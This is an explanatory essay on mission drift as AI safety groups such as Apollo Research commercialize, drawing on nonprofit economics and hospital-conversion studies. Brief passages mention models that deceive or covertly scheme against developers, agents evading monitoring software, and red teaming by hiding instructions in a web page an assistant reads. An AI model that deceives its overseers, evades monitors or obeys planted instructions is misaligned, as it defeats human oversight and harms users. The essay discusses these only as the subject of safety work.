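# Mission drift when AI safety organizations sell their tools

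## What is mission drift, and how do AI safety organizations go commercial?

AI safety organizations work to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from everyday failures to people losing control of very capable systems. Many began as charities or grant-funded research groups, and some now sell what they build. Their customers include governments, businesses that use AI, and frontier developers (the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

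Most of what AI safety organizations sell falls into four categories. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will deceive the people supervising it. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read. Monitoring software tracks what a model does as it works and flags or blocks actions it should not take. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, to explain or change its behavior.

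Below, commercialization means earning revenue from a tool or service like these. Conversion means changing legal form or ownership from nonprofit or public to for-profit. An organization can commercialize for years without converting.

### What counts as drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift away from an organization's stated purpose in what it does, whom it serves or what it will report. This definition leaves out motives, so an outsider can assess drift from what the organization publishes and sells, who its customers are and which findings reach the public, without deciding whether the founders still care about the mission.

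Mission drift is easiest to follow in the work an organization does. Suppose a group sets out to test whether the most capable models deceive their operators, and five years later most of its engineers work on stopping retail chatbots from promising refunds. The newer work is useful, and someone should do it, but it isn't what the group set out to do.

An organization can keep running the same tests but start serving different people with the results. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its models from within the company. One of them, Goodfire, sells interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the primary audience for Goodfire's assignment is OpenAI's own researchers. Another group, the nonprofit lab Transluce, will write a public report and give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the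 OpenAI Foundation's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire has not drifted, since it set out to help companies understand their own models. Transluce would have drifted if its work came to be primarily for OpenAI's researchers.

It is harder for outsiders to tell what an organization will report, because they can't see findings that nobody publishes. The terms it works under give some indication, and these can restrict reporting even when the organization isn't paid. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but it has accepted that OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information and that it will not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce kept the right to tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions. Outsiders could notice if a later contract dropped that right.

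Organizations also change course because they have learned something, which is not drift. Apollo Research, an evaluator based in London, studies scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the group's main research had moved from testing current models for scheming to studying how scheming would arise in later ones. The group argued that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Readers can judge that argument on its merits, and a commercial motive for the change is hard to find, since developers most obviously want to buy tests of the models they are about to release. Some cases will be less clear, because a capable writer can find a mission-based reason for almost any profitable decision. A fair check is whether the reason would still be persuasive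 if the opposite decision were the profitable one.

Business failure is also different from mission drift. A company that builds a good safety monitor but closes because it finds too few buyers has failed without drifting, and so has a charity whose grants run out. But financial trouble can lead to drift, because an organization with three months of cash left will consider contracts it would have refused with two years of cash. Drift, as defined here, is not necessarily harmful, since a founding mission can be mistaken, and customers who decline to pay for it may be the first to notice.

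### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit may charge for its work and end the year with money left over, but it may not pay that money out to owners, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. If a nonprofit evaluator charges a developer $5 million for tests that cost it $4 million, the remaining million has to go toward its purpose, such as more tests, better computers or a reserve for bad years. Staff may draw reasonable salaries, but no founder can take a dividend and no investor can buy a share. A nonprofit that wants to grow quickly therefore has to fund that growth with gifts, loans and fees.

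A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It can issue shares, pay dividends and sell itself like any other company. OpenAI's commercial arm became a PBC in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The directors' duty is loose, because the law requires them only to "balance" mission against profit, as The News International noted before the change. In Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not customers or the public, can sue a board for failing to do this.

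The rule against nonprofits paying dividends is easier to check than the rule that a board must weigh a public purpose. An accountant can establish whether a nonprofit paid a dividend, but whether a board gave enough weight to a public purpose is a matter of opinion, and the board's own opinion usually prevails.

Some scholars doubt that legal form matters much. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic, a PBC with a trust attached. She concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of building frontier models, which keeps sending each company back to investors. That explanation applies only partly to tool sellers, because they need much less capital. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025, whereas Apollo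 started with a little over $2 million. For a small evaluator, the amount of outside capital it takes may matter more than its legal form.

### Four routes to revenue

The smallest step toward going commercial is to charge fees while remaining a nonprofit. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits the lab to sell evaluations and products to AI developers as long as it discloses the payment, although it had not carried out any paid evaluations as of November 3, 2026. An organization that takes this step changes only its sources of income and keeps its legal form and the constraint that comes with it.

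Other groups are PBCs from the start. Goodfire, a PBC according to its *About Us* page, sells interpretability tools and help in using them. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Founders who choose this route have no charitable assets to transfer and no donors to disappoint. But researchers have no nonprofit period to compare the company against, which makes any drift harder to measure.

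A third option is for a nonprofit to become a for-profit. Apollo did so in January 2026, and Luthien, a much younger organization that builds products for AI coding agents, soon followed. Luthien gave practical reasons for converting. It had joined Seldon Lab, a startup program that requires a for-profit structure. Grants were also coming too slowly to keep up with its market, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to rule on whether donors could deduct their gifts.

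Finally, a developer can buy the toolmaker. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software automates red teaming for businesses. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the software open source and to continue serving existing customers. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI also considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, but Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable by other means.

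An organization can take these routes one after another. Apollo earned fees as a nonprofit before it converted, and its new legal form would not by itself stop a developer from buying it.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

In May 2023, Apollo Research introduced itself as a third-party auditor of frontier models (Apollo Research, 2023). Its chief concern was deception, meaning models that appear to share their developers' aims but do not. It had a team of eight researchers and engineers. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, an existing research charity that received donations for Apollo and extended its tax-exempt status to the project. Apollo told donors that the full amount of any gift marked for Apollo would go to the project.

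Early money came mostly from philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) lists a June 2023 grant of $1,535,480 to Apollo Research, recommended by the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support.

Apollo Research discussed becoming a for-profit in its launch post. It expected to leave its sponsor after six to twelve months and named auditing, red teaming and interpretability tools as things it might sell, but said it was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives of this path." It would have preferred philanthropic or public sources to pay for everything. The decision would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both made money and increased safety.

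By that summer the plan was firmer. Apollo Research wrote in a funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that it intended to become a PBC within a year so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funders. One supporter, Marcus Abramovitch, praised the project warmly in the comments but wrote that he would prefer a nonprofit to a company selling auditing and red teaming.

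The year became two and a half, and Apollo sold its work in the meantime anyway. By December 2024, when it wrote its *18-month update*, Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and had income from contracts with governments and frontier developers as well as donations. It had averaged about nine months of funding in hand. Its leaders were still looking for philanthropists who would commit a million dollars or more on a recurring basis, and they reported that the search had taken a meaningful amount of their time away from technical work and management. A new American entity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had just gained nonprofit status, and the group planned to leave its sponsor early in 2025. At that point, Apollo appeared to be on its way to becoming an independent charity.

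In November 2025, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) described the group's practice of asking the organizations it evaluates to pay fair market value. On January 20, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and explained why.

The first reason concerned Apollo's mission. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Under "scale," it argued that safety research and tools lagged drastically behind what frontier systems required, and that a PBC could more easily grow large enough to catch up. In the long term, it envisioned AI spreading through the whole economy and safety becoming a large market, which it wanted to help build and shape.

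These reasons are nearly the same one, that Apollo wanted to be larger than it thought a nonprofit could be. The founders had set two conditions in 2023, and the January announcement covers the product but doesn't mention the shortage of donations. The complaints about fundraising a year earlier suggest that the shortage was also a reason.

Apollo Research planned to sell products through a team separate from its researchers, starting with a monitor for AI coding agents (programs that write and run software with little supervision). To pay for the team, it raised a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. The investment firm 50Y led the round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, which has also backed Goodfire, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, and the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo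 did not say how much it raised, but said investors had offered more than it could accept.

Donors were to keep funding part of the governance work and some of the research. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a value set by an outside firm, and it reserved board seats for directors responsible for putting the mission first. As of January, the nonprofit had not settled its future, except that it intended to spend its remaining funds in keeping with its mission.

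After less than a year, it is too early to call any change lasting. Apollo Research had planned to keep its product team separate from research, but by May that team had become half of a monitoring team whose research and product groups "feed into each other," as Apollo wrote. The team's product, Watcher, is for corporate security teams and engineers, a new kind of customer for Apollo. The subject of the work is less new, since Apollo had already planned in December 2024 to turn to methods for keeping a scheming model under control.

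Early evidence suggests that Apollo's willingness to report problems publicly has not drifted. Its founders promised in 2023 to say so widely if their tools proved inadequate, and in the fall of 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified in the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. That December, Apollo complained publicly about its own pilot inside OpenAI. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, objected that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

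An evaluator afraid of losing a developer's goodwill would have had reason to keep quiet. But OpenAI had agreed beforehand that Apollo Research could publicly explain the limits of its work, a condition Apollo called essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Warnings about hidden misbehavior also don't hurt a company that sells monitoring. A harder test would be whether Apollo published a damaging finding about a paying customer's model.

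### How researchers study conversions

Ten months of evidence from a single conversion is not enough to show what conversion does. Hospitals, health insurers and microfinance lenders have converted in larger numbers and over longer periods, which makes it possible to compare them. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which takes the change at organizations that converted and subtracts the change at similar ones that did not.

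We can explain it with four invented figures for the share of spending that two groups of hospitals devote to free care for patients who cannot pay.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that converted | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Hospitals that stayed nonprofit | 7% | 6% | −1 point |

Free care fell from 6% to 4% at the hospitals that converted and from 7% to 6% at those that didn't, so the estimated effect of conversion is (4 − 6) − (6 − 7) = −1, a fall of one percentage point. Looking only at the converted hospitals would overstate the effect as two points, since free care also fell by a point where nobody converted, perhaps because more patients had gained insurance. Comparing the two groups only after conversion would also give two points, because the converted hospitals were already a point lower beforehand.

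The answer depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the first group's free care would have changed by the same amount as the second group's if the first group had not converted. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look at earlier years. If the gap between the groups held steady at one point for a decade before the conversions, the assumption is plausible.

Often the gap was not steady before conversion because organizations do not convert at random, a problem called selection. Subtraction removes a constant difference in level, but not a difference in trend. A hospital that is losing money is more likely to look for a buyer, and it may already have been cutting free care. If the converting hospitals had been losing half a point more than the others in each earlier period, then half of the estimated effect is probably an old decline that would have continued under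 any owner. The bias can also run the other way, because a hospital that sells itself after one unusually bad year would probably have recovered somewhat without the sale, and the new owners get credit for the recovery. Good studies therefore match converted organizations with others that had similar finances and trends, and follow both for several years before and after conversion.

AI safety organizations present the same difficulty, with far fewer cases. Before Apollo converted to a PBC, it had commercial contracts, trouble raising donations and a published plan to convert. Comparing it with a lab that stayed nonprofit would mix the effect of conversion with the effects of those other factors. Comparing the four groups inside OpenAI has a similar problem. Apollo and Goodfire are PBCs, while Transluce and the evaluator METR are nonprofits, but OpenAI also gave each group a different question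 and different access. If Transluce's findings turn out blunter than Goodfire's, the cause could be legal form, or it could be that OpenAI asked one of them for a public assessment and the other for help with its training runs.

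## Why would selling a tool change what a safety organization does?

The usual explanation for why selling would matter begins with buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic version in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), arguing that profit-seeking firms serve buyers well when buyers can compare products, agree on clear terms and check that the seller kept to them. Hwang and Lund (2025) retell his example of nursing homes in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Residents are often too frail to judge their care, complain to managers or move elsewhere. An insurer often pays the bill, and it has less at stake in the quality of care.

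Hansmann called this contract failure. A nonprofit home has just as many chances to skimp, but the nondistribution constraint stops anyone from keeping the savings as profit, so families have some reason to trust it. He accepted that an organization without a profit motive might run less efficiently, but he thought the extra trust outweighed this where quality was hard enough to judge.

Some of what AI safety organizations sell is like nursing care, in that buyers can't easily judge parts of its quality. A bank that buys monitoring software for its AI agents can see within weeks whether alerts arrive quickly and how many are false, but it can't easily see whether the software would catch an agent that was trying to evade it. An agent may never try this while the bank is a customer, and if one does and the software misses it, the bank may not find out.

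Hwang and Lund think contract failure explains less than Hansmann hoped. Nonprofit foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the car-parts maker Mahle, whose customers can judge the goods for themselves. Hospitals and nursing homes now have public ratings, and Hwang and Lund doubt that people give much thought to legal form when choosing one. These are good objections to a theory of why nonprofits exist, but they do less damage to the narrower idea that nonprofits cut fewer of the corners customers can't see. That could be true even if no customer knew the organization was a nonprofit.

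### What contracts leave out

A buyer may know exactly what it wants and still be unable to put it in a contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem for services such as prisons, which a government can run itself or pay a company to run. A prison manager can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, some of which harm quality. The contract covers neither, because nobody can list in advance every change a manager might think of.

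Let e be the effort a manager puts into cutting costs, c(e) the money saved and b(e) the damage to quality. A private contractor keeps the savings and bears none of the damage, so it keeps cutting until another unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, where c′(e) = 1. Society would want it to stop earlier, where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, because the damage counts too. A government employee needs the government's permission for any change, so must take the damage into account. But the employee gets less of the reward for a good idea, so has less reason to look for one. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality may be higher or lower.

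Their evidence on prisons is limited, as they acknowledge, but it shows how a contractor can save money by lowering quality. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to inmates and staff over fifteen months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three highly, and the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won an immigration detention contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR was still able to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

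Hart and colleagues compare companies with governments, while the question here is how companies compare with nonprofits. The head of a nonprofit doesn't need a government's permission to cut costs, so if nonprofits do cut fewer corners than companies, something else must be holding them back.

### Nonprofit status as a commitment

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models how an organization's legal form affects the quality of what it sells. In the model, a founder chooses a legal form, sells a product at an agreed price and only then decides how good to make it. In a for-profit firm, every dollar the founder saves on quality is a dollar of income. In a nonprofit, the founder can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office, longer vacations or an easier workload, and a dollar of perks is worth less to the founder than a dollar of cash. Either founder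 also suffers for shoddy work through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. Because the nonprofit founder suffers just as much but gains less, the nonprofit delivers higher quality where buyers can't see it.

Customers foresee this and pay more. Even an entirely selfish founder might therefore choose to run a nonprofit, because giving up the right to profits makes a promise of quality believable. Founders who care more about quality have a further reason to choose it. This complicates later comparisons, because some of the difference between nonprofits and companies may come from their founders.

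The commitment fails if the founder can collect money as a nonprofit, convert, and keep the surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer considered the commitment fairly credible under American law, which restricts what a converted firm can do with those profits. Apollo's purchase of its nonprofit's intellectual property at an outside valuation was a safeguard of this kind. It protects what the charity had built up, but future customers will deal with a company that can pay dividends. Glaeser and Shleifer also found that nonprofit status becomes less attractive as profits grow, because the founder can take them only as perks. If so, pressure to convert should rise with demand. Apollo's conversion fits that pattern, although Apollo said it converted because it needed to expand.

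*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the whole approach. It argues that poor quality saves managers effort as well as money, so nonprofit and for-profit managers will both cheat. It also argues that because buyers can compare prices even when they can't compare quality, prices fall until only the worst product is worth selling. Much of the disagreement is about how much managers value an easier workload. Glaeser and Shleifer count it as a perk and assume it is worth less than cash. If a nonprofit's director values a shorter week as highly as the money, nonprofit status does nothing to protect quality. How many directors feel that way is hard to settle in theory, which is one reason the record of actual conversions matters.

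### Measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Selling a tool can change an organization's work even if nobody intends to lower its standards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied people who divide their attention between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks it can't. They begin with proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

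Home renovation gives a starker result. Homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, though they easily could. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to qualities the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk. The result depends on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. A bonus then does harm by drawing that effort toward the deadline and away from everything else.

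For a toolmaker, sales work like the bonus. A clearer dashboard might win a contract this quarter, while nobody can quantify the monitor's chances of catching a deceptive model two years from now. Even if a company pays its engineers fixed salaries, it still needs the contract, so managers will tend to assign people to the dashboard.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also identify two ways to reduce the problem. An employer can give measurable tasks to one person and unmeasurable ones to another, which is roughly what Apollo planned when it proposed a product team separate from its researchers. The problem also shrinks when doing one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then encourages both. Apollo's later arrangement, in which product and research teams inform each other's work, could work this way if customers' data exposes failures that the researchers want to study. It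 could also let urgent customer requests take up most of the researchers' time.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 units of effort to divide between visible features, x, and hidden safety, y. Features bring in revenue of 20√x, and hidden safety produces a public benefit of 20√y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on either achieves less than the one before.

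Let d be the value that the people in charge place on a dollar of revenue, and m the weight they give to the hidden benefit. The team chooses x and y to maximize

d · 20√x + m · 20√y, where x + y = 100.

At the best split, one more unit of effort is worth the same in either use. On features it adds 10d/√x, and on hidden safety it adds 10m/√y. Setting these equal gives √y/√x = m/d, and therefore

y/x = (m/d)².

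Suppose a nonprofit and a for-profit company care equally about safety, so m is 0.5 for both. The company's d is 1, while the nonprofit's is 0.5 because its leaders can enjoy a surplus only as perks.

| | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on visible features | 50 | 80 |
| Effort on hidden safety | 50 | 20 |
| Revenue | 141 | 179 |
| Hidden benefit | 141 | 89 |

The company earns about 26% more than the nonprofit and produces about 37% less hidden benefit, although its leaders care just as much about safety. If they cared twice as much (m = 1), they would also spend 50 units on hidden safety.

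In the example, selling and converting to a for-profit each also shift effort from hidden safety to features, so staying a nonprofit limits the shift but doesn't prevent it. A team with no customers to attract and no donors to impress would put all 100 units of effort into hidden safety. It moves 50 units to features once it starts selling as a nonprofit, and another 30 if it converts to a for-profit.

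Suppose buyers learn to recognize half of the hidden benefit and pay for it. Revenue becomes 20√x + 10√y, and the rule becomes y/x = (m/d + 0.5)². For the company, this ratio is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, so it returns to 50 units of hidden safety. The nonprofit rises to about 69. With these numbers, better-informed buyers raise the company's hidden safety as much as nonprofit status would have. The amounts depend on the numbers chosen, but both organizations will do more hidden safety work whenever buyers start paying for it.

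### Where drift should be worst

Four predictions follow, and the histories of hospitals, insurers and lenders offer a chance to check them.

Drift should be worse where customers can't easily see quality. Hart and colleagues see little danger in private garbage collection, because a company that hires worse workers or neglects its trucks does little harm to the service. They worry much more about prisons, where undertrained guards can do serious harm that no contract fully rules out. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) predicted that profit-seeking owners would spend on pleasant rooms and good food while cutting care that patients can't observe. An AI safety company is likewise more likely to maintain its software's speed and convenience than its ability to detect rare sabotage.

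Drift should also be worse where the seller has market power, since customers with no alternative can't leave when quality declines. Hart and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which many firms compete at every level of quality and buyers can tell the levels apart. A firm that lowers quality then has to lower its price to match, and private supply works as well as it can. If buyers can't judge quality, competition may instead reward whoever is cheapest, as *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* argues. More competition among AI safety vendors should therefore improve the qualities that customers can check, but it could make the others worse.

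An organization that can drop unprofitable clients has another way to drift. Critics of school vouchers worry that a private school paid the same amount for every child will find ways to turn away children with learning or behavioral problems without breaking its contract. They have a similar worry about hospitals turning away very sick patients. Suppose an AI evaluator charges $200,000 for a standard test. Testing for a large software company might cost the evaluator $120,000, while testing for a university group with an unusual model costs $250,000. If the evaluator is under pressure to grow, it has an obvious reason to stop working with the university. Its tests for everyone else could remain excellent, so a study of their quality wouldn't show the change.

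The last prediction is that drift should be worse when the party being judged is the one paying. Buyers of nursing care or monitoring software want quality even if they can't see it. A developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model may prefer a gentler one, so helping the buyer see quality can backfire. Suppose the payer in the worked example can tell how demanding the test is and pays less for a tougher one, which cuts revenue by a quarter of the hidden benefit. The rule becomes y/x = (m/d − 0.25)², and hidden safety drops to 36 units at the nonprofit and about 6 at the company.

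Diamond sellers face a version of this problem, since buyers need someone other than the seller to vouch for a stone. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies diamonds, is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. Legal form is only one protection, however, and how an evaluator is paid may matter as much.

### The case for selling anyway

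The worked example makes nonprofits look too good because it leaves out their donors, most of whom can't see hidden quality either. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply to Hansmann, Ira Ellman argued that contract failure is really a donor's problem and that it confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. A grantmaker funding AI safety research has to rely on proposals, published papers and the opinions of people it trusts. A lab that depends on grants will be tempted to produce whatever looks good to a grantmaker relying on those sources, so x in the example could just as well stand for work that impresses funders.

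Donors can also have their own interests. Hwang and Lund cite the example of Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $45 million in its nonprofit years and promised to cover whatever it could not raise elsewhere. In 2018 he said its best path was to sell itself to Tesla, his car company. OpenAI refused, and Musk left its board and later sued it for betraying its mission. Hwang and Lund note that a donor's involvement can keep managers focused on a charity's purpose, but that Musk's proposal could also be seen as an attempt to use OpenAI's technology to benefit his other companies.

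A shortage of money can also make a nonprofit behave like a company. In a later version of their model, Glaeser and Shleifer assume that each additional dollar of perks is worth less than the last. Donations then improve quality, because an organization with enough money has less to gain from earning more. But for a lab that is nearly out of money, the next contract may be worth so much that d rises to 1 or higher, and at d = 1 the worked example gives 20 units of hidden safety, the same as for the company. A conversion that brings secure funding might therefore, for a while, leave an organization freer to do unprofitable work than it was as a struggling charity.

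Revenue can also free an organization from depending on a few donors. That dependence is a serious concern in AI safety, where a handful of funders support much of the nonprofit work. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, ended in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. For American nonprofits as a whole, the share of operating spending covered by private contributions fell from 53.5% in 1964 to 23.6% in 1993, according to figures that Glaeser and Shleifer cite.

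But the gain in independence may be smaller than it looks. Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies that donations fall by a dollar for every dollar an organization earns elsewhere, because donors expect their money to make less difference. Actual donors probably don't respond so exactly, but City Year, an American national service charity, had great difficulty finding private donors early on, evidently because it already had substantial public funding. An evaluator that starts charging developers could lose some of its grants and end up relying on three developers whose models it judges, instead of three foundations that have no models of their own. Revenue from hundreds of small customers would make an organization much more independent.

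Commercial sellers also have stronger reasons to innovate. In the model of Hart and colleagues, private contractors put at least as much effort into improving quality as government employees do, and usually more, because they keep a larger share of the reward. This matters in a young field whose tools are still poor. Customers also report problems quickly. A company whose monitor is too slow to use will hear about it within days, whereas a grant-funded lab might publish a method and never learn that nobody adopted it. Sales are good evidence that a tool is usable, but much weaker evidence of qualities that customers can't see.

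The most persuasive argument for selling is scale. The company in the worked example devotes only a fifth of its effort to hidden safety, but it could match the nonprofit's 50 units by growing to 250 units of effort. If the nonprofit stays at 100 and the company grows tenfold, the company does four times as much hidden safety work. That is essentially Apollo's case for converting. The argument depends on how much faster a company can grow than a nonprofit, and on whether its investors and staff would otherwise have put their money and time into safety. Hiring twenty researchers away from nonprofit labs, for example, adds less safety work than hiring twenty who would otherwise have worked on something else.

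Size also helps more with some kinds of work than with others. Research findings add up, so a company that spends a small share of a large budget on publishing them can contribute more than a devoted charity. A mediocre monitor used by a thousand companies may be better than an excellent one used by ten, provided the thousand would otherwise have had nothing and don't take more risks because they trust it. But a lenient evaluator does more harm as it grows, because more people rely on its verdicts.

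## What happened to patients when hospitals became for-profit?

American hospitals have become for-profit often enough for researchers to test some of these predictions. Cutler and his coauthor Jill Horwitz counted about 330 nonprofit hospitals, out of roughly 5,000, that converted between 1970 and 1995. The best evidence is about older patients, because researchers can trace their hospital stays and deaths through Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over.

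Most hospitals that converted were short of money. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) reviewed case studies of sixteen hospitals that changed owners between 1993 and 1996. All but one reported current or expected financial trouble, and few wanted to change their mission. The number of community hospitals fell from 5,830 in 1980 to 4,956 in 1999, and some would have closed without a new owner. Apollo converted to keep up with demand in a growing market, so its investors have less reason to begin by cutting costs. Conversion may therefore put more pressure on a hospital's mission than on an AI safety organization's.

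### Deaths rose after conversions in the 1980s and 1990s

Picone and colleagues followed 73,503 Medicare admissions at 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. In that time, 133 of the hospitals switched from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership, and 81 switched the other way. The researchers compared death rates around the time of each conversion with rates five or more years before it. They adjusted for factors including patients' age, income, diagnoses and ability to look after themselves, and used the remaining hospitals to account for national trends.

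One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients' chance of dying within a year of admission was 9.2 percentage points higher than it had been five or more years before the conversion. That is a very large increase, given that 27% of all patients in the study died within a year. Death rates at these hospitals had barely changed up to the year of conversion, so the increase doesn't appear to continue an earlier trend.

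The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty.

| Death within | Compared with the hospital's own past: 1–2 years after | 3+ years after | Compared within the same area: 1–2 years after | 3+ years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
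| 30 days | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Six months | +5.1 | −1.6 | +8.5* | +4.6* |
| One year | +9.2* | +0.1 | +11.7* | +5.2* |

Both methods show more deaths soon after conversion, but only the area comparison shows lasting harm. When converted hospitals are compared with their own past, the average death rate is back to normal after three years. The area comparison, which makes a single adjustment for how converting hospitals already differed from others, still shows about five extra deaths per hundred patients.

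Picone and colleagues generally prefer the comparison with a hospital's own past, with good reason. Admissions three or more years after conversion come mostly from hospitals that converted early in the period. If those hospitals had been weaker all along, their permanent weakness would look like lasting harm in the area comparison. But the comparison with a hospital's own past doesn't settle the question either, because its estimate of roughly zero could be off by 7 points in either direction.

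Even the main result rests on few patients. The averages in the paper imply that only about 200 admissions fell one to two years after a for-profit conversion, so a rise of 9.2 percentage points in the death rate means about 18 more deaths than expected. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 17 points. Based on these figures, some harm is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Cost cutting may explain the rise in deaths. Operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs, had been falling before conversion, but three or more years afterward they were 6 percentage points higher than at the start. Staff numbers were lowest one to two years after conversion, when deaths peaked. Total pay fell much faster than staff numbers in the year of conversion, which suggests the hospitals lost more of their skilled employees. Staffing and pay later recovered somewhat. Picone and colleagues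 think the new managers cut too deeply, saw the results and relented.

Deaths did not rise at the 81 hospitals that left for-profit ownership, which suggests that a change of owner does not in itself disrupt a hospital enough to raise deaths. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a rise of 9 points. Three or more years later, one-year deaths at these hospitals were 11 points lower than at the start, but this drop was significant only at the 10% level, and the area comparison did not confirm it.

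Sicker patients do not seem to explain the deaths either. Hospitals recorded more serious diagnoses after for-profit conversions, but they had a reason to exaggerate because Medicare pays more for serious diagnoses. Patients' predicted risk of death, calculated without the diagnosis score, was about the same as at the start.

### Weaker evidence from the same years

Sloan, one of Picone's coauthors, also analyzed hospital discharge records from 1988 to 1996. He found that conversion to for-profit had no effect on deaths in the hospital, although more patients developed pneumonia as a complication. The records ended at discharge, so they would have missed anyone who went home too early and later died.

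*Changes in Hospital Quality after Conversion in Ownership Status* (Farsi, 2004) studied older heart patients in California, where 15 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit between 1990 and 1998 and 11 for-profit hospitals became nonprofit. After the for-profit conversions, the share of heart-attack patients who died in the hospital rose by 1.9 percentage points, against a statewide average of about 13%. This increase was significant only at the 10% level. Heart-attack deaths had been falling slightly at these hospitals before they converted, and when Farsi ignored that trend, the estimate shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. Deaths from heart failure did not change.

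At the California hospitals that became nonprofit, the heart-failure death rate rose by a statistically significant 1.8 percentage points, where the statewide average was about 6%. The profit motive doesn't easily explain that increase. Farsi concluded that ownership is unlikely to affect every dimension of hospital quality in the same direction. So few hospitals converted that a handful of unusual ones could also account for much of what he found. However, a national study by Shen, which Farsi cites, found significantly more deaths among heart-attack patients after for-profit conversions.

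### Later conversions

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found no harm from hospital conversions in the 2000s. They compared 237 converting hospitals with 631 matched ones, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). Financial margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 at the others, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Death rates did not change meaningfully, and neither did the hospitals' scores for giving recommended care or their proportions of poor, disabled and minority patients. Jha told reporters that ownership is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, according to AJMC's *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status* (2014).

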